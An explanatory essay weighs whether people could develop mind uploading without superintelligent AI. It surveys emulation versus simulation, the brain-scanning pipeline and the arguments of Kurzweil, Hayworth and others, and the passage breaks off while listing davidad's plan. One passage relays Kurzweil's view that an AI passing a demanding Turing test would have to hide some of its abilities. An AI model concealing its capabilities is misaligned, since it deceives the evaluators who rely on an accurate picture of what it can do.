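# Can humans develop mind uploading without superintelligent AI?

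## What mind uploading is, and what it would mean for an AI to design it

Mind uploading means reproducing the workings of a particular person's brain in a computer, so that the copy thinks and remembers as that person does. Nobody has uploaded a person, a mouse or even a worm. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, and roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. These figures come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. An upload would have to reproduce how the network of neurons behaves, including the effects of a lifetime of experience.

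A small research field has formed around mind uploading since *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a roadmap of the technologies required. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Among those who think uploading is achievable, some see it as a large engineering project that human scientists can finish. Others, many of them transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology), expect that a superintelligent AI will have to design it. Judging between these views requires some agreement on what counts as an upload and what counts as an AI designing one.

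### Emulation and simulation

The usual technical route to an upload is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. A simulation is less demanding because it only has to match a system's outputs, by any means.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. Better training on the same diary would not fix the model's problem, because the diary contains far less information than is needed to work out the state of the writer's brain.

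Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in symbols. Suppose a brain has a state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that takes account of inputs *I*, and suppose a second rule *g* turns that state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A computer model has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, after a one-to-one translation between the model's states and the brain's. The diary model might get *O* nearly right on familiar questions, but its *F* is unrelated to the writer's *f*.

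Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow, so even an excellent copy would soon diverge from the original in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the noise in a living brain. The copy would then do something the original might just as well have done.

A laptop program that emulates an old games console copies the logic of the console's processor and memory but ignores the physics of its transistors, and the games still run properly. Nobody yet knows what level of detail a brain emulation would need. Modelling neurons and synapses might be enough, or the model might have to include particular proteins.

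The definitions matter because lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain has been emulated. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company had connected a simplified model of the fly's brain to a virtual fly body. The model was based on the fly's connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the brain model only issued commands such as "go forward" or "groom", and ready-made controllers in the virtual body produced the movements. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Two weeks later other researchers got a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a digital fly body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

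Uploading, unlike emulation in general, also requires the copy to carry a particular individual's memories. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* classes a copy without them as a generic model. A faithful emulation of a typical human brain would therefore be a major scientific achievement but not an upload.

### From a brain to a running copy

Most serious proposals follow a scan-and-copy route, which has six steps:

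1. Preserve the brain. Technicians treat it with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place after death.
2. Scan it. They cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they swell the tissue with a gel until a light microscope can pick out the synapses.
3. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron from image to image, people correct its mistakes, and the result is a connectome.
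4. Find the neuron rules: how neurons respond to input within seconds, and how their connections change over hours and days.
5. Run the model on a computer, with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensation and movement.
6. Test it, by comparing its internal activity and its behaviour with those of the original.

These steps follow one brain through the process, but the research can happen in a different order. A scan captures the brain at a single moment, so the neuron rules have to come largely from recordings and experiments on living tissue, which can begin long before anyone scans a human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also points out that every upload needs its own scan, because most of what distinguishes one person from another probably lies in the wiring, while the neuron rules may be closer to a single expense for the whole field.

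The steps also constrain each other. Scanning destroys the brain, so if a team later discovers that its model needs a molecule the microscopes didn't record, it can't scan that brain again. The memo's author would want at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, to go through the whole process before a human one.

Gradual replacement is the main alternative to scan-and-copy. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a version in which tiny devices enter a living brain and each attaches to one neuron. The device learns to imitate that neuron, takes its place, and moves on to another, until a computer does all the brain's work. Some people find this less alarming than having their brain sliced, because there is no single moment when the original stops and the copy starts. It looks technically harder, because the devices would have to measure a living, changing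 organ while connecting to it seamlessly at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Sandberg and Bostrom note that anyone who could build such devices could also use them to take a brain apart and scan it, and conclude that gradual replacement is unlikely to come first. The argument over whether people can develop uploading is therefore mostly about scan-and-copy.

Whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original are different questions, and Chalmers treats them that way. Both sides of the dispute over who could design an upload assume that uploading is possible in principle.

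### How much of the work AI does

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Published definitions set somewhat different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written largely at Google DeepMind, requires only the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

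Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in a passage Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity*. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at design. That is roughly why people expect a superintelligence to be good at inventing uploading.

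Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It would need perhaps a tenth of the time. That is a far larger research effort than brain emulation has now, with a few hundred people working on it directly.

Full superintelligence requires breadth as well as skill. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes it from the "domain-specific" kind, which vastly outdoes people in one field but is useless outside it. Genewein and colleagues likewise don't count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligence. A program that traced neurons without error would still be narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task.

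With those terms in place, it is possible to distinguish four degrees of AI involvement in uploading.

The lowest is ordinary software, which follows instructions people wrote to control the microscopes, store the images and solve the equations of a neuron model.

Connectome research already depends on narrow AI as a tool. According to McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of human proofreaders spent six years mapping the fly brain with the help of various AI tools. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a path to a complete map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That estimate rests on three breakthroughs, one of which is a tracing tool from Google. In all this work, people decide what to map and what to do with the map.

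AGI doing research under human direction would have a larger role. It might propose rules for how neurons behave, plan experiments, write the modelling code and look for errors. People would still set the aims, choose between designs and decide whether a test was good enough.

In the case where AI does the most, a superintelligence designs the whole system. It works out how much detail the copy needs, how to capture that detail, what rules neurons follow and how to check the result. People might supply laboratories and permission but not understand why the design works.

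*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a similar but general scale by Morris and colleagues, which runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. At the expert level, the AI leads while people give guidance or do parts of the task. Real systems will not always fit neatly on such a scale. Genewein and colleagues mention AI producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and converting a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Those systems are far too versatile to call narrow, yet Genewein and colleagues do not consider current models general enough to be AGI. Researchers have begun to use AI in this in-between way to map brains. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT, builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help construct wiring diagrams.

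The dispute is only about whether a superintelligence must design the whole system. Those who think people can build an upload still expect to use AI, and Zanichelli and colleagues list better AI tracing among the things the field most needs. If engineers succeed with the help of narrow AI, they will have shown that people can do it. An upload developed with AGI as the research staff would be harder to classify, since most of the thinking might not be human, but it would still have been developed without the superintelligence that the other side says is required.

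### Necessity, priority and speed

People who say that AI will bring about uploading may be making any of three claims.

The necessity claim is that people could never design uploading without a superintelligence. It is about the limits of human ability and doesn't imply when, or whether, uploading will happen. Suppose the neuron rules are too complicated for any human team ever to work out, and AI stalls short of superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues consider unlikely at or near the human level. The necessity claim would then be true, but nobody would ever upload because there would be no superintelligence to design it. A superintelligence could also be necessary without being sufficient. Genewein and colleagues give uploading human brains as an example of something that even AI far beyond human level might not manage.

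The priority claim is that superintelligence will arrive before people finish developing mind uploading, and so will design it. This can be true even if people could have finished on their own. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar position. It argues that anyone trying to emulate a brain would learn enough about how brains learn to make brain-like AGI possible, and that somebody would presumably build it before the emulation was ready. The essay grants that a perfectly secret project with unlimited time could reach emulation first. Because its argument is about AGI, it supports the priority claim only if superintelligence follows before people complete an upload.

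The speed claim is that people could develop mind uploading on their own, but AI will make it much faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts emulation decades away without AGI and several years away once AGI exists. The memo's author also expects AGI to come first, but AI can save time without being superintelligent. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, thanks to faster microscopes and AI tracing. If similar savings continued for decades and no one could yet build superintelligence, the speed claim could be true even though the priority claim was false.

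The necessity and speed claims cannot both be true, since the speed claim grants that people could do the work alone. Both would be false if people could manage alone and AI could do little to shorten the slowest steps. Either is compatible with the priority claim. Even a well-supported forecast of superintelligence within ten years is therefore evidence about who is likely to design uploading first, but doesn't settle whether people could have done it alone given another fifty years.

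## The case that superintelligent AI will have to design it

The best-known version of this view comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and researcher at Google. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass the Turing test, conversing by text so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. He expects AI to improve itself and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to mature during the 2030s. By 2045, he predicts, people will have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence millions of times, which he calls the Singularity.

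In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said the test should be hard, lasting for hours with a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. He thinks an AI that could pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. He expects the AI to be far ahead of the best people in most fields by then, which is already close to superintelligence.

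Uploading comes later in Kurzweil's sequence. *The Singularity is Far* (Boing Boing, 2011), a neuroscientist's reply to him, reports that he forecasts it for the late 2030s. By then, he expects scans to be precise to the level of molecules and scientists to completely understand the rules that neurons follow.

In some of Kurzweil's descriptions, the AI does the work itself. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his plan for re-creating his late father. An AI would send nanobots (robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller) to recover DNA from his father's remains. It would send more into Kurzweil's own brain to collect his memories of his father, then write a program that behaved as his father had. Kurzweil accepts that one can argue this would not be his father. It would also be a simulation rather than an upload, because nobody would have scanned his father's brain.

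Kurzweil didn't always give AI this role. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, Kurzweil (2000) predicted that by 2030 people would be able to scan a brain and re-create its design electronically. He presented this as a way to get human-level intelligence into a machine, and the article doesn't mention an AI designer. He based the prediction on miniaturisation, writing that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so a scanner one millimetre across would reach the size of a blood cell in about 28 years. He also pointed to the Human Genome Project, which was finishing on time even though sceptics had expected it to take thousands of years.

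So in 2000 Kurzweil made none of the three claims about AI. He later made the priority claim, since he came to expect AI to overtake people before anyone uploads, and something like the speed claim. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave Moderna's Covid vaccine as an example of computers speeding up biology. He said simulation produced the design in two days and testing took another ten months. He expects simulations of the whole body to cut the testing to days too.

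His forecast also makes it harder to distinguish human designers from AI ones, because he expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and describes AI as an extension of ourselves. If a team of researchers designed an upload in 2040 while doing most of their thinking on remote computers, both sides of the dispute could cite it as evidence for their view.

### How nanobots would scan a living brain

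Kurzweil's nanobots would be seven or eight thousandths of a millimetre across, about as wide as a red blood cell. A doctor would inject billions of them, which together would pass through every capillary in the brain. They would scan from inside the brain because scanners can already pick out very fine detail when the scanning tip is right next to its target. In MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil said the plan was already feasible except for size and cost.

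As they travelled, the nanobots would record each neuron's position, connections and contents, including the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. They would share the data over a wireless network, and computers outside the body would assemble it into a map. With a billion nanobots, each would have to cover a cube of tissue about a tenth of a millimetre wide, containing roughly 86 neurons and 170,000 synapses.

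They would be on the wrong side of a barrier, however. The cells lining the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that little besides oxygen, glucose and a few other small molecules gets through. Kurzweil has discussed several ways round this:

- A nanobot could be small enough to slip between the cells. It would have to be 20 nanometres wide or less, about a hundred carbon atoms, and he concedes that this leaves too little room for useful equipment.
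- A larger nanobot could stay in the capillary and push a very thin arm through the wall. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so the arm would need to reach only about 50 thousandths of a millimetre.
- It could stay in the capillary and scan through the wall with light or some other signal, perhaps with one group of nanobots transmitting and another receiving.
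- It could break through the wall, move between the brain cells, and repair the damage behind it. Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanorobots on paper, compares this to a burrowing mole.

If any of these worked, the person would survive the scan, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of scan-and-copy. A second scan might also be possible if the first one missed something.

Progress has been slower than Kurzweil expected, and he has moved his prediction for working nanobots from the 2020s to the 2030s. Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'* reported that, about a decade ago, researchers had used devices made of DNA to release drugs inside living cockroaches and had put other devices into the stomach lining of mice. Releasing a drug is much simpler than mapping 170,000 synapses and transmitting the result.

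### Karnofsky and Bostrom

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on nanobots. In his *Digital People FAQ*, he says he thinks AI advances this century could quickly lead to detailed computer versions of particular people. He finds uploading the easiest route to defend. He guesses that existing computers might be able to run an upload and that its virtual surroundings could be quite simple, since it could do a lot just by talking, reading and typing. The hard part is the neuroscience of observing and describing the key details of what brains do.

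Karnofsky sees no good way to forecast when neuroscientists will know enough to create digital people, and says they are nowhere near that point. Based on their work alone, he would have little reason to expect digital people soon, but he thinks they could arrive within a few decades because people might first invent something, most likely advanced AI, that makes all scientific research much faster.

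Karnofsky's claim is about speed. He calls the neuroscience "potentially a very long road, but not an endless one", so he evidently thinks people could complete it. The AI in his argument doesn't have to be superintelligent either, since an AGI that did a century's worth of neuroscience in ten years would be enough.

In *FAQ*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum for transhumanists, Bostrom (1998) called superintelligence the last invention that humans will ever need to make. Once it existed, it could take care of further science and technology "more efficiently than humans could". If that is right, the superintelligence would take over the development of anything people hadn't invented by then, including uploading. But Bostrom's claim is about efficiency and doesn't imply that people couldn't invent these things themselves.

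The same post also describes the opposite order, with uploading coming before superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that transhumanists tended to want to become superintelligent themselves, and hoped to do it either by gradually improving their biological brains or by uploading. An upload running a thousand times faster than a living brain would count as what he called weak superintelligence. On this plan, people have to develop uploading first, or at least without a superintelligence to help them. Ten years later, Bostrom co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation.

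Some transhumanists expect AI to develop uploading for them, while others have seen uploading as a way to keep up with AI or get ahead of it. Kurzweil, Karnofsky and Bostrom do not claim in these texts that uploading requires superintelligent AI.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo sceptical about how useful uploads would be, comes closest to arguing that superintelligent AI will have to design mind uploading. It says in passing that working out the neuron rules "requires near-AGI capabilities" and that nobody can usefully do it in advance. But near-AGI is far short of superintelligence, and the memo's estimate of decades without AGI suggests that its author thinks people would eventually succeed.

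Even so, the arguments that mind uploading requires superintelligent AI deserve an answer, whether or not a prominent author has endorsed that conclusion.

### Is the brain too complex for human designers?

One argument is that an upload requires a correct account of how brains work, and that no human team could ever produce one. If both premises are true, people can't develop uploading. The conclusion that a superintelligence will develop it also depends on a superintelligence being able to produce that account, which isn't guaranteed.

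Doubts about human ability are old. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter wondered whether our brains might be too weak to understand themselves. He noted that a giraffe's brain is built much like ours, yet a giraffe will never work out how its own brain functions.

Even Kurzweil rejects this. He thinks human intelligence is just above the level needed, and cites the models that scientists have already built of neurons and of whole brain regions. He adds that a system is often easier to describe than its parts. For example, a model of how the pancreas regulates insulin is much simpler than a complete model of one insulin-producing cell would be. This argument works better for AI than for uploading, because a simplified model of a brain region might be enough to build a machine that thinks, but one person's memories presumably lie in the details that the model leaves out.

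A better answer for uploading is that people could build an emulation without understanding how a brain produces thought. They would need the wiring, which a scan supplies, and the rules for how each type of neuron behaves. The human brain has between a hundred and a thousand types of neuron, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, so different teams could work on different types, and no single scientist would have to understand the whole brain.

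The rules that neurons follow could still turn out to be too complicated for people to work out. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that given what scientists know now, it is hard to imagine how anyone could transfer a consciousness to a machine. A record of serious attempts that failed would help show that the task is beyond people, but according to the memo's cost estimates, nobody has yet tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron.

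### Are the tools beyond human engineering?

A different argument is about equipment:

1. Uploading a person requires scanning a living brain from the inside, or some other method far better than slicing.
2. Human engineers could never build the machines for this.
3. A superintelligence could.
4. So only a superintelligence can make uploading possible.

The opening premise is doubtful. Slicing destroys the brain, but nobody has shown that it loses anything an upload needs, and in 2000 Kurzweil himself described slicing a frozen brain as one way to upload it. Someone who refuses to be uploaded by a method that kills them has a reason to wait for nanobots, but that has no bearing on whether people can make uploads by slicing.

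The claim that nanobots are beyond human engineers is better supported. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, told Miles that a nanobot would need a source of power, would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies, and would have to move through the tiny spaces between brain cells without harming the proteins and sugars that fill them. Linden thought the 2030s were too early, which is a weaker objection than saying that nanobots can't be built.

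The physicist Richard Jones has a more basic criticism. Nanobots are often designed like ordinary machines, with rigid parts and moving arms made of something as hard as diamond. In his book *Soft Machines* (2004), Jones argues that such machinery is badly suited to very small scales, where water molecules constantly knock parts about, surfaces stick to one another, and water behaves like a thick syrup. Cells are full of working molecular machines, so some form of nanotechnology is possible. But those machines are soft, and they use the knocking and sticking that would jam tiny gears. These effects get worse as parts get smaller, so they are a bigger problem for Kurzweil's 20-nanometre arm than for the blood-cell-sized robot carrying it.

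If Jones is right, a superintelligence might do no better. The memo's author doubts that it could find a fundamentally better way to scan, because the features that matter are about 15 nanometres wide and spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Some of the information might be predictable from the person's genes or from scans of other people, but a vast amount presumably exists only in that person's brain.

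Existing ways of imaging a living brain are nowhere near good enough. The memo puts the finest detail in functional MRI at about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube that wide contains about 140,000 synapses. Two-photon microscopy, which uses laser light to make molecules in the tissue glow, is a hundred times sharper but reaches only about a millimetre deep. These limits arise because noise affects MRI more as the points in the image get smaller and because tissue scatters light, not because the instruments are poorly made.

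Two newer methods avoid photographing slices, though both still need a dead brain at some stage. One, a form of X-ray imaging, can show details smaller than 40 nanometres in preserved tissue without cutting it. So far it has worked only on samples tens of micrometres across, using the intense X-rays from a particle accelerator, and scanning a human brain at its present speed would take millions of years. The other, DNA barcoding, uses viruses to give each neuron in a living brain its own genetic label. Researchers then dissect the brain and read the labels to find which neurons connect. These viruses are the kind of soft machine that Jones would expect to work, but they would have to reach all 86 billion neurons, and the method doesn't record the shapes and molecules that a microscope can.

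The memo adds that there may be a limit on how fast information can leave a living brain, because no known channel could carry out petabytes (millions of gigabytes) without damaging the tissue. The difficulty depends heavily on what the nanobots send. A finished wiring map comes to about two petabytes. Sending that over a month would take less than a gigabyte per second, which ordinary network equipment can handle, although nobody has done it from a billion separate transmitters inside a skull. The raw images are far larger, at around 10²¹ bytes, and would take nearly 400 terabytes per second to send in a month. The nanobots would therefore have to trace the wiring themselves and send only the results. If there were a billion of them, each the size of a blood cell, each would have to process about a terabyte of images while the brain around it kept changing.

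An obvious objection is that today's engineers can't set limits on what a superintelligence could invent. A doctor in 1900 would not have guessed that a magnet and radio waves could produce a picture of a living brain. The memo presents its conclusion as a judgement of what is likely, and its author admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives.

The reply is fair against anyone who says a better scan is impossible, but it is much weaker support for the claim that superintelligence is necessary, which needs more than ignorance about what a superintelligence could do. If physics rules out scanning a living brain at this level of detail, a superintelligence can't do it either. If physics allows it and the obstacle is engineering, human engineers might manage it given enough time. The necessity claim is true only if nanobots are physically possible, permanently beyond human engineers,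 and the only way to get a good enough scan. That could be the case, since a soft machine that works among the molecules of a living brain might have too many interacting parts for any human team ever to design correctly. But nobody has shown that this is our situation, and slicing would have to fail as well.

A superintelligence might need less data than people would to upload a mind. If it understood brains well enough to predict much of the wiring from a coarser scan, it could use microscopes that people would find inadequate. How much less data it would need depends on how much of a person is predictable, which nobody knows yet.

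If the memo is right, a superintelligence that wanted to upload someone would use more and better versions of tools that people already have. It would preserve the brain, cut it up and photograph it, using many more microscopes than anyone has now and much better software.

### AI is advancing faster than neuroscience

The remaining argument is for the priority claim. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive before neuroscientists finish, and that it would then do the rest of the work better than they could. Because this argument doesn't depend on any limit to human ability, it is much easier to defend than the arguments for the necessity claim.

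Funding is one reason to think that AGI will arrive before mind uploading. The memo estimates that brain emulation receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions, roughly ten thousand times as much. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and says that everyone who has thought about the question seems to agree that emulation will take longer. Some writers also argue that brain research would itself produce AGI before it produced an upload.

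A superintelligence would still need people to let it do the work, or at least not stop it. The memo describes a future in which governments halt AI development because of the danger and emulation catches up in the meantime. Its author thinks this is unlikely, but it would give human scientists the time that the priority claim assumes they won't have.

The funding gap could also change, since it reflects what investors and governments have chosen to pay for. According to the memo, AI-scale spending on emulation would bring it meaningfully closer, but probably no one will spend that much on it before AGI arrives.

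## The case that human engineers can build it

The best-known argument that people can develop mind uploading is that they can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, which is also the reply to the complexity objection above. Sandberg and Bostrom made this argument in their 2008 roadmap, which resulted from a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. Several participants, including the neuroscientists Kenneth Hayworth and Randal Koene and the economist Robin Hanson, have made their own cases for uploading. They think uploading is achievable but don't all agree on how much neuroscience has to come first.

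### Copying without understanding

According to the roadmap, engineers who have a database of the brain's parts and the rules its neurons follow don't have to program in reasoning or memory, because these should emerge when the parts interact as they did in the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of brain waves. Suppose the brain binds separate features into one concept through synchronised firing. Engineers who didn't know this would still reproduce the synchrony if their model neurons and connections were accurate.

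Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, provided they know the language it is written in. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that computers, brain scans and models of each type of cell would all have to improve, and thought they might be good enough within about a century.

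Hanson's condition about knowing the language is hard to meet. Programmers can look up how an old computer works because people designed it. Neuroscientists have no manual for the brain, so they have to work out the rules neurons follow by experimenting on it.

Hanson also expected uploads to arrive before human-level AI. He had asked people with at least 20 years in AI research how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, and at that rate reaching it would take two to four centuries in total. AI has since advanced far faster, so he was probably wrong about the order, but the porting argument doesn't depend on which comes first.

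The Lifeboat Foundation essay *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* points out that the brain, unlike other things engineers build, already exists. Someone who found an unfamiliar machine could reproduce it by copying the arrangement of its parts, but couldn't safely change it without learning how it worked. An emulation built without that understanding would also be hard to repair. If the first one fell silent or had a seizure, its builders would need to know enough about normal brains to find the fault.

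Sandberg and Bostrom accept this. They write that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", since scientists need theories to decide which data to collect and to work out what a working brain should do. But they claim that emulation requires far less understanding than explaining intelligence or consciousness would.

The roadmap also describes how more computing power could make up for less understanding. It lists eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. A model near the top needs relatively little computing, but its builders must understand what each region of the brain does. Models at lower levels have vastly more parts, but those parts obey simpler and better-known laws. A team that couldn't find a simple rule for some kind of synapse might therefore model the chemistry inside it. This partly answers the worry that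 the rules governing neurons are too complicated for people to work out, although a more detailed model also needs more measurements, and the lowest levels may be too demanding for any computer.

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between a network of simplified neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others thought early emulations might have to include the states or positions of groups of proteins.

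All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that the details below some level can be ignored. A laser has it, because physicists can predict the beam without following every atom, but turbulent water doesn't, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If brains also lack scale separation, whole brain emulation is infeasible, and a superintelligence using the same approach would presumably fail too.

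The roadmap divides the work into two phases. In the first, researchers scan and model small pieces of nervous system to find out how much detail an emulation needs. The second begins once they have a pipeline that can turn tissue into a running model with little human help. They would then move from worms and insects to mice, larger mammals and finally people. At the insect stage, they could train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation had kept the training.

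No single technology has to be finished before work on the others can start, so many groups can work at once. But slow progress in one area reduces the demand for results in the others. Faster microscopes are less useful, for example, if nobody can process the images.

Koene later co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on whole brain emulation and has since set up a group to update the roadmap.

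### Apollo and the Wright brothers

In *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping*, Hayworth (2012) calls scanning a whole brain an "enormous engineering challenge" but thinks uploading is unlikely to need radically new science. Hayworth used to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Chronicle Review reported that as a graduate student he built a machine in his garage that changed how scientists cut brain tissue for electron microscopes.

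In that paper he compares the task to the Apollo programme. When President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, the only American who had been to space was Alan Shepard, whose short flight earlier that month didn't reach orbit. But Kennedy's advisers were fairly sure that the main difficulty was building larger rockets and better guidance systems of kinds that already existed. Hayworth thinks electron microscopes are at a similar stage. They can already image a speck of brain in enough detail to trace its wiring, and the problem is to do this for a whole brain. He estimated that this would take three million microscopes ten years and cost over $100 billion.

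Hayworth first proposes a "Connectome Observatory", in which 100 microscopes would share one preserved human brain, cut up so that any part could be imaged on request. It would cost about $200 million, roughly as much as a large ground-based telescope, and neuroscientists would apply for time on it as astronomers do. In ten years it would image about 35 cubic millimetres, or 0.003 per cent of the brain. Hayworth compares this to Alan Shepard's spaceflight, as a small demonstration that would justify the full programme.

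The Apollo comparison works well for building microscopes but less well for modeling neurons. Engineers in 1961 already knew the laws of motion and could calculate how powerful a moon rocket had to be. Nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation for an upload, because nobody knows the rules that neurons follow.

Hayworth is more confident than this suggests because he thinks the mind's software is mostly digital. He relies on ACT-R, a theory by the psychologist John Anderson and others. According to ACT-R, the mind holds a few symbols at a time (such as "I see a coffee cup") and compares them with thousands of learned if-then rules. Every 50 to 100 milliseconds, a matching rule changes the symbols or starts an action. Memories in the theory are also discrete items that are either retrieved or not.

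If that's right, a copy only has to fire the same rules and recall the same memories. It could get many neurons slightly wrong, much as a computer gives the right answer despite small variations in voltage. Hayworth adds that the brain probably stores each rule and memory redundantly across many synapses, which would let the copy tolerate even more errors.

Luke Muehlhauser questioned this in a 2014 interview, *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*, noting that a 1,100-page handbook of cognitive neuroscience doesn't seem to mention ACT-R. Hayworth replied that the theory had produced over a thousand publications, but in cognitive science, and that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of it. He added that the link between theories like ACT-R and networks of neurons was one of the weakest in the field, and that he was working on it himself. His claim that uploading needs no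 radically new science therefore depends partly on a theory that nobody had yet fully connected to the brain.

The comparison with the Wright brothers comes from the same interview. Before aeroplanes existed, someone could have argued that flying machines must be possible because birds fly, and that in the worst case an inventor could copy a bird's flapping in every detail. Hayworth considers this argument sound, but it would not have helped the Wrights build anything, because they needed to understand lift, drag and thrust. He thinks the plan to copy every low-level detail of a brain is similarly useful for showing that uploading is possible in principle, but that people who want to build an upload should start from the best available theories of how the mind works.

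He therefore disagrees with the roadmap about what will happen. He accepts that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, but seriously doubts they will do it that way. He expects neuroscientists to understand the brain deeply, at every level, well before anyone has the technology to upload a person, and to know by then which details to leave out.

Hayworth's example, which he meant to be controversial, is a group of cells that limit how many neurons in the cortex fire at once. Someone emulating a brain without knowing what these cells were for would have to model each of them accurately. Hayworth expects future engineers to leave them out and write the limit directly into the software. He thinks that if this damaged the mind, much simpler experiments would have revealed it long before anyone tried a human upload.

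If human brains are too weak to understand themselves, like the giraffe's in Hofstadter's example, Hayworth's preferred route won't work. The roadmap's route still could, since it only requires people to understand the brain's parts. Hayworth doesn't say that deep understanding is required, so he could also fall back on that slower method.

### Possible does not mean soon

Hayworth told Muehlhauser that human brain emulation was "almost unimaginably difficult" and that it was "ludicrous" to expect significant progress toward it in the next decade or two. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) calls each step of uploading a straightforward extrapolation from existing technology, but he sets his story of a routine upload in 2110. In *Skeptic* magazine, Hayworth (2015) defends uploading as an achievable long-term goal but says he is not claiming it will happen within the next few decades.

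He can be patient because he thinks people could have their brains preserved while they wait. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) proposes offering terminal patients a chemical procedure that would preserve the brain's wiring, in the hope of revival "decades or centuries later". Whether engineers finished in 2060 or 2160 would matter little to someone preserved that way, but the date matters much more for the priority claim, because a schedule measured in centuries leaves plenty of time for superintelligence to arrive first.

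### davidad's plan

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has proposed a much faster plan, describing it as the first concrete one that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". Its purpose is to help make AI safe. Uploaded safety researchers could think much faster than living ones, and might be easier to trust than an AI that had never been human.

*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion between davidad, Sandberg and two others, goes through the plan in detail. Its main parts are:

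1. Record the activity of living human neurons, using pieces of tissue thin enough to see through.
2. Scan the same tissue after death, recording the proteins in the neurons' membranes as well as their shapes and connections.
3. Train a machine-learning model to predict, from the scan alone, the equations that describe how the tissue behaved when it was alive.
4. Scan a whole preserved human brain in the same way, and use the trained model to turn that scan into a running emulation.

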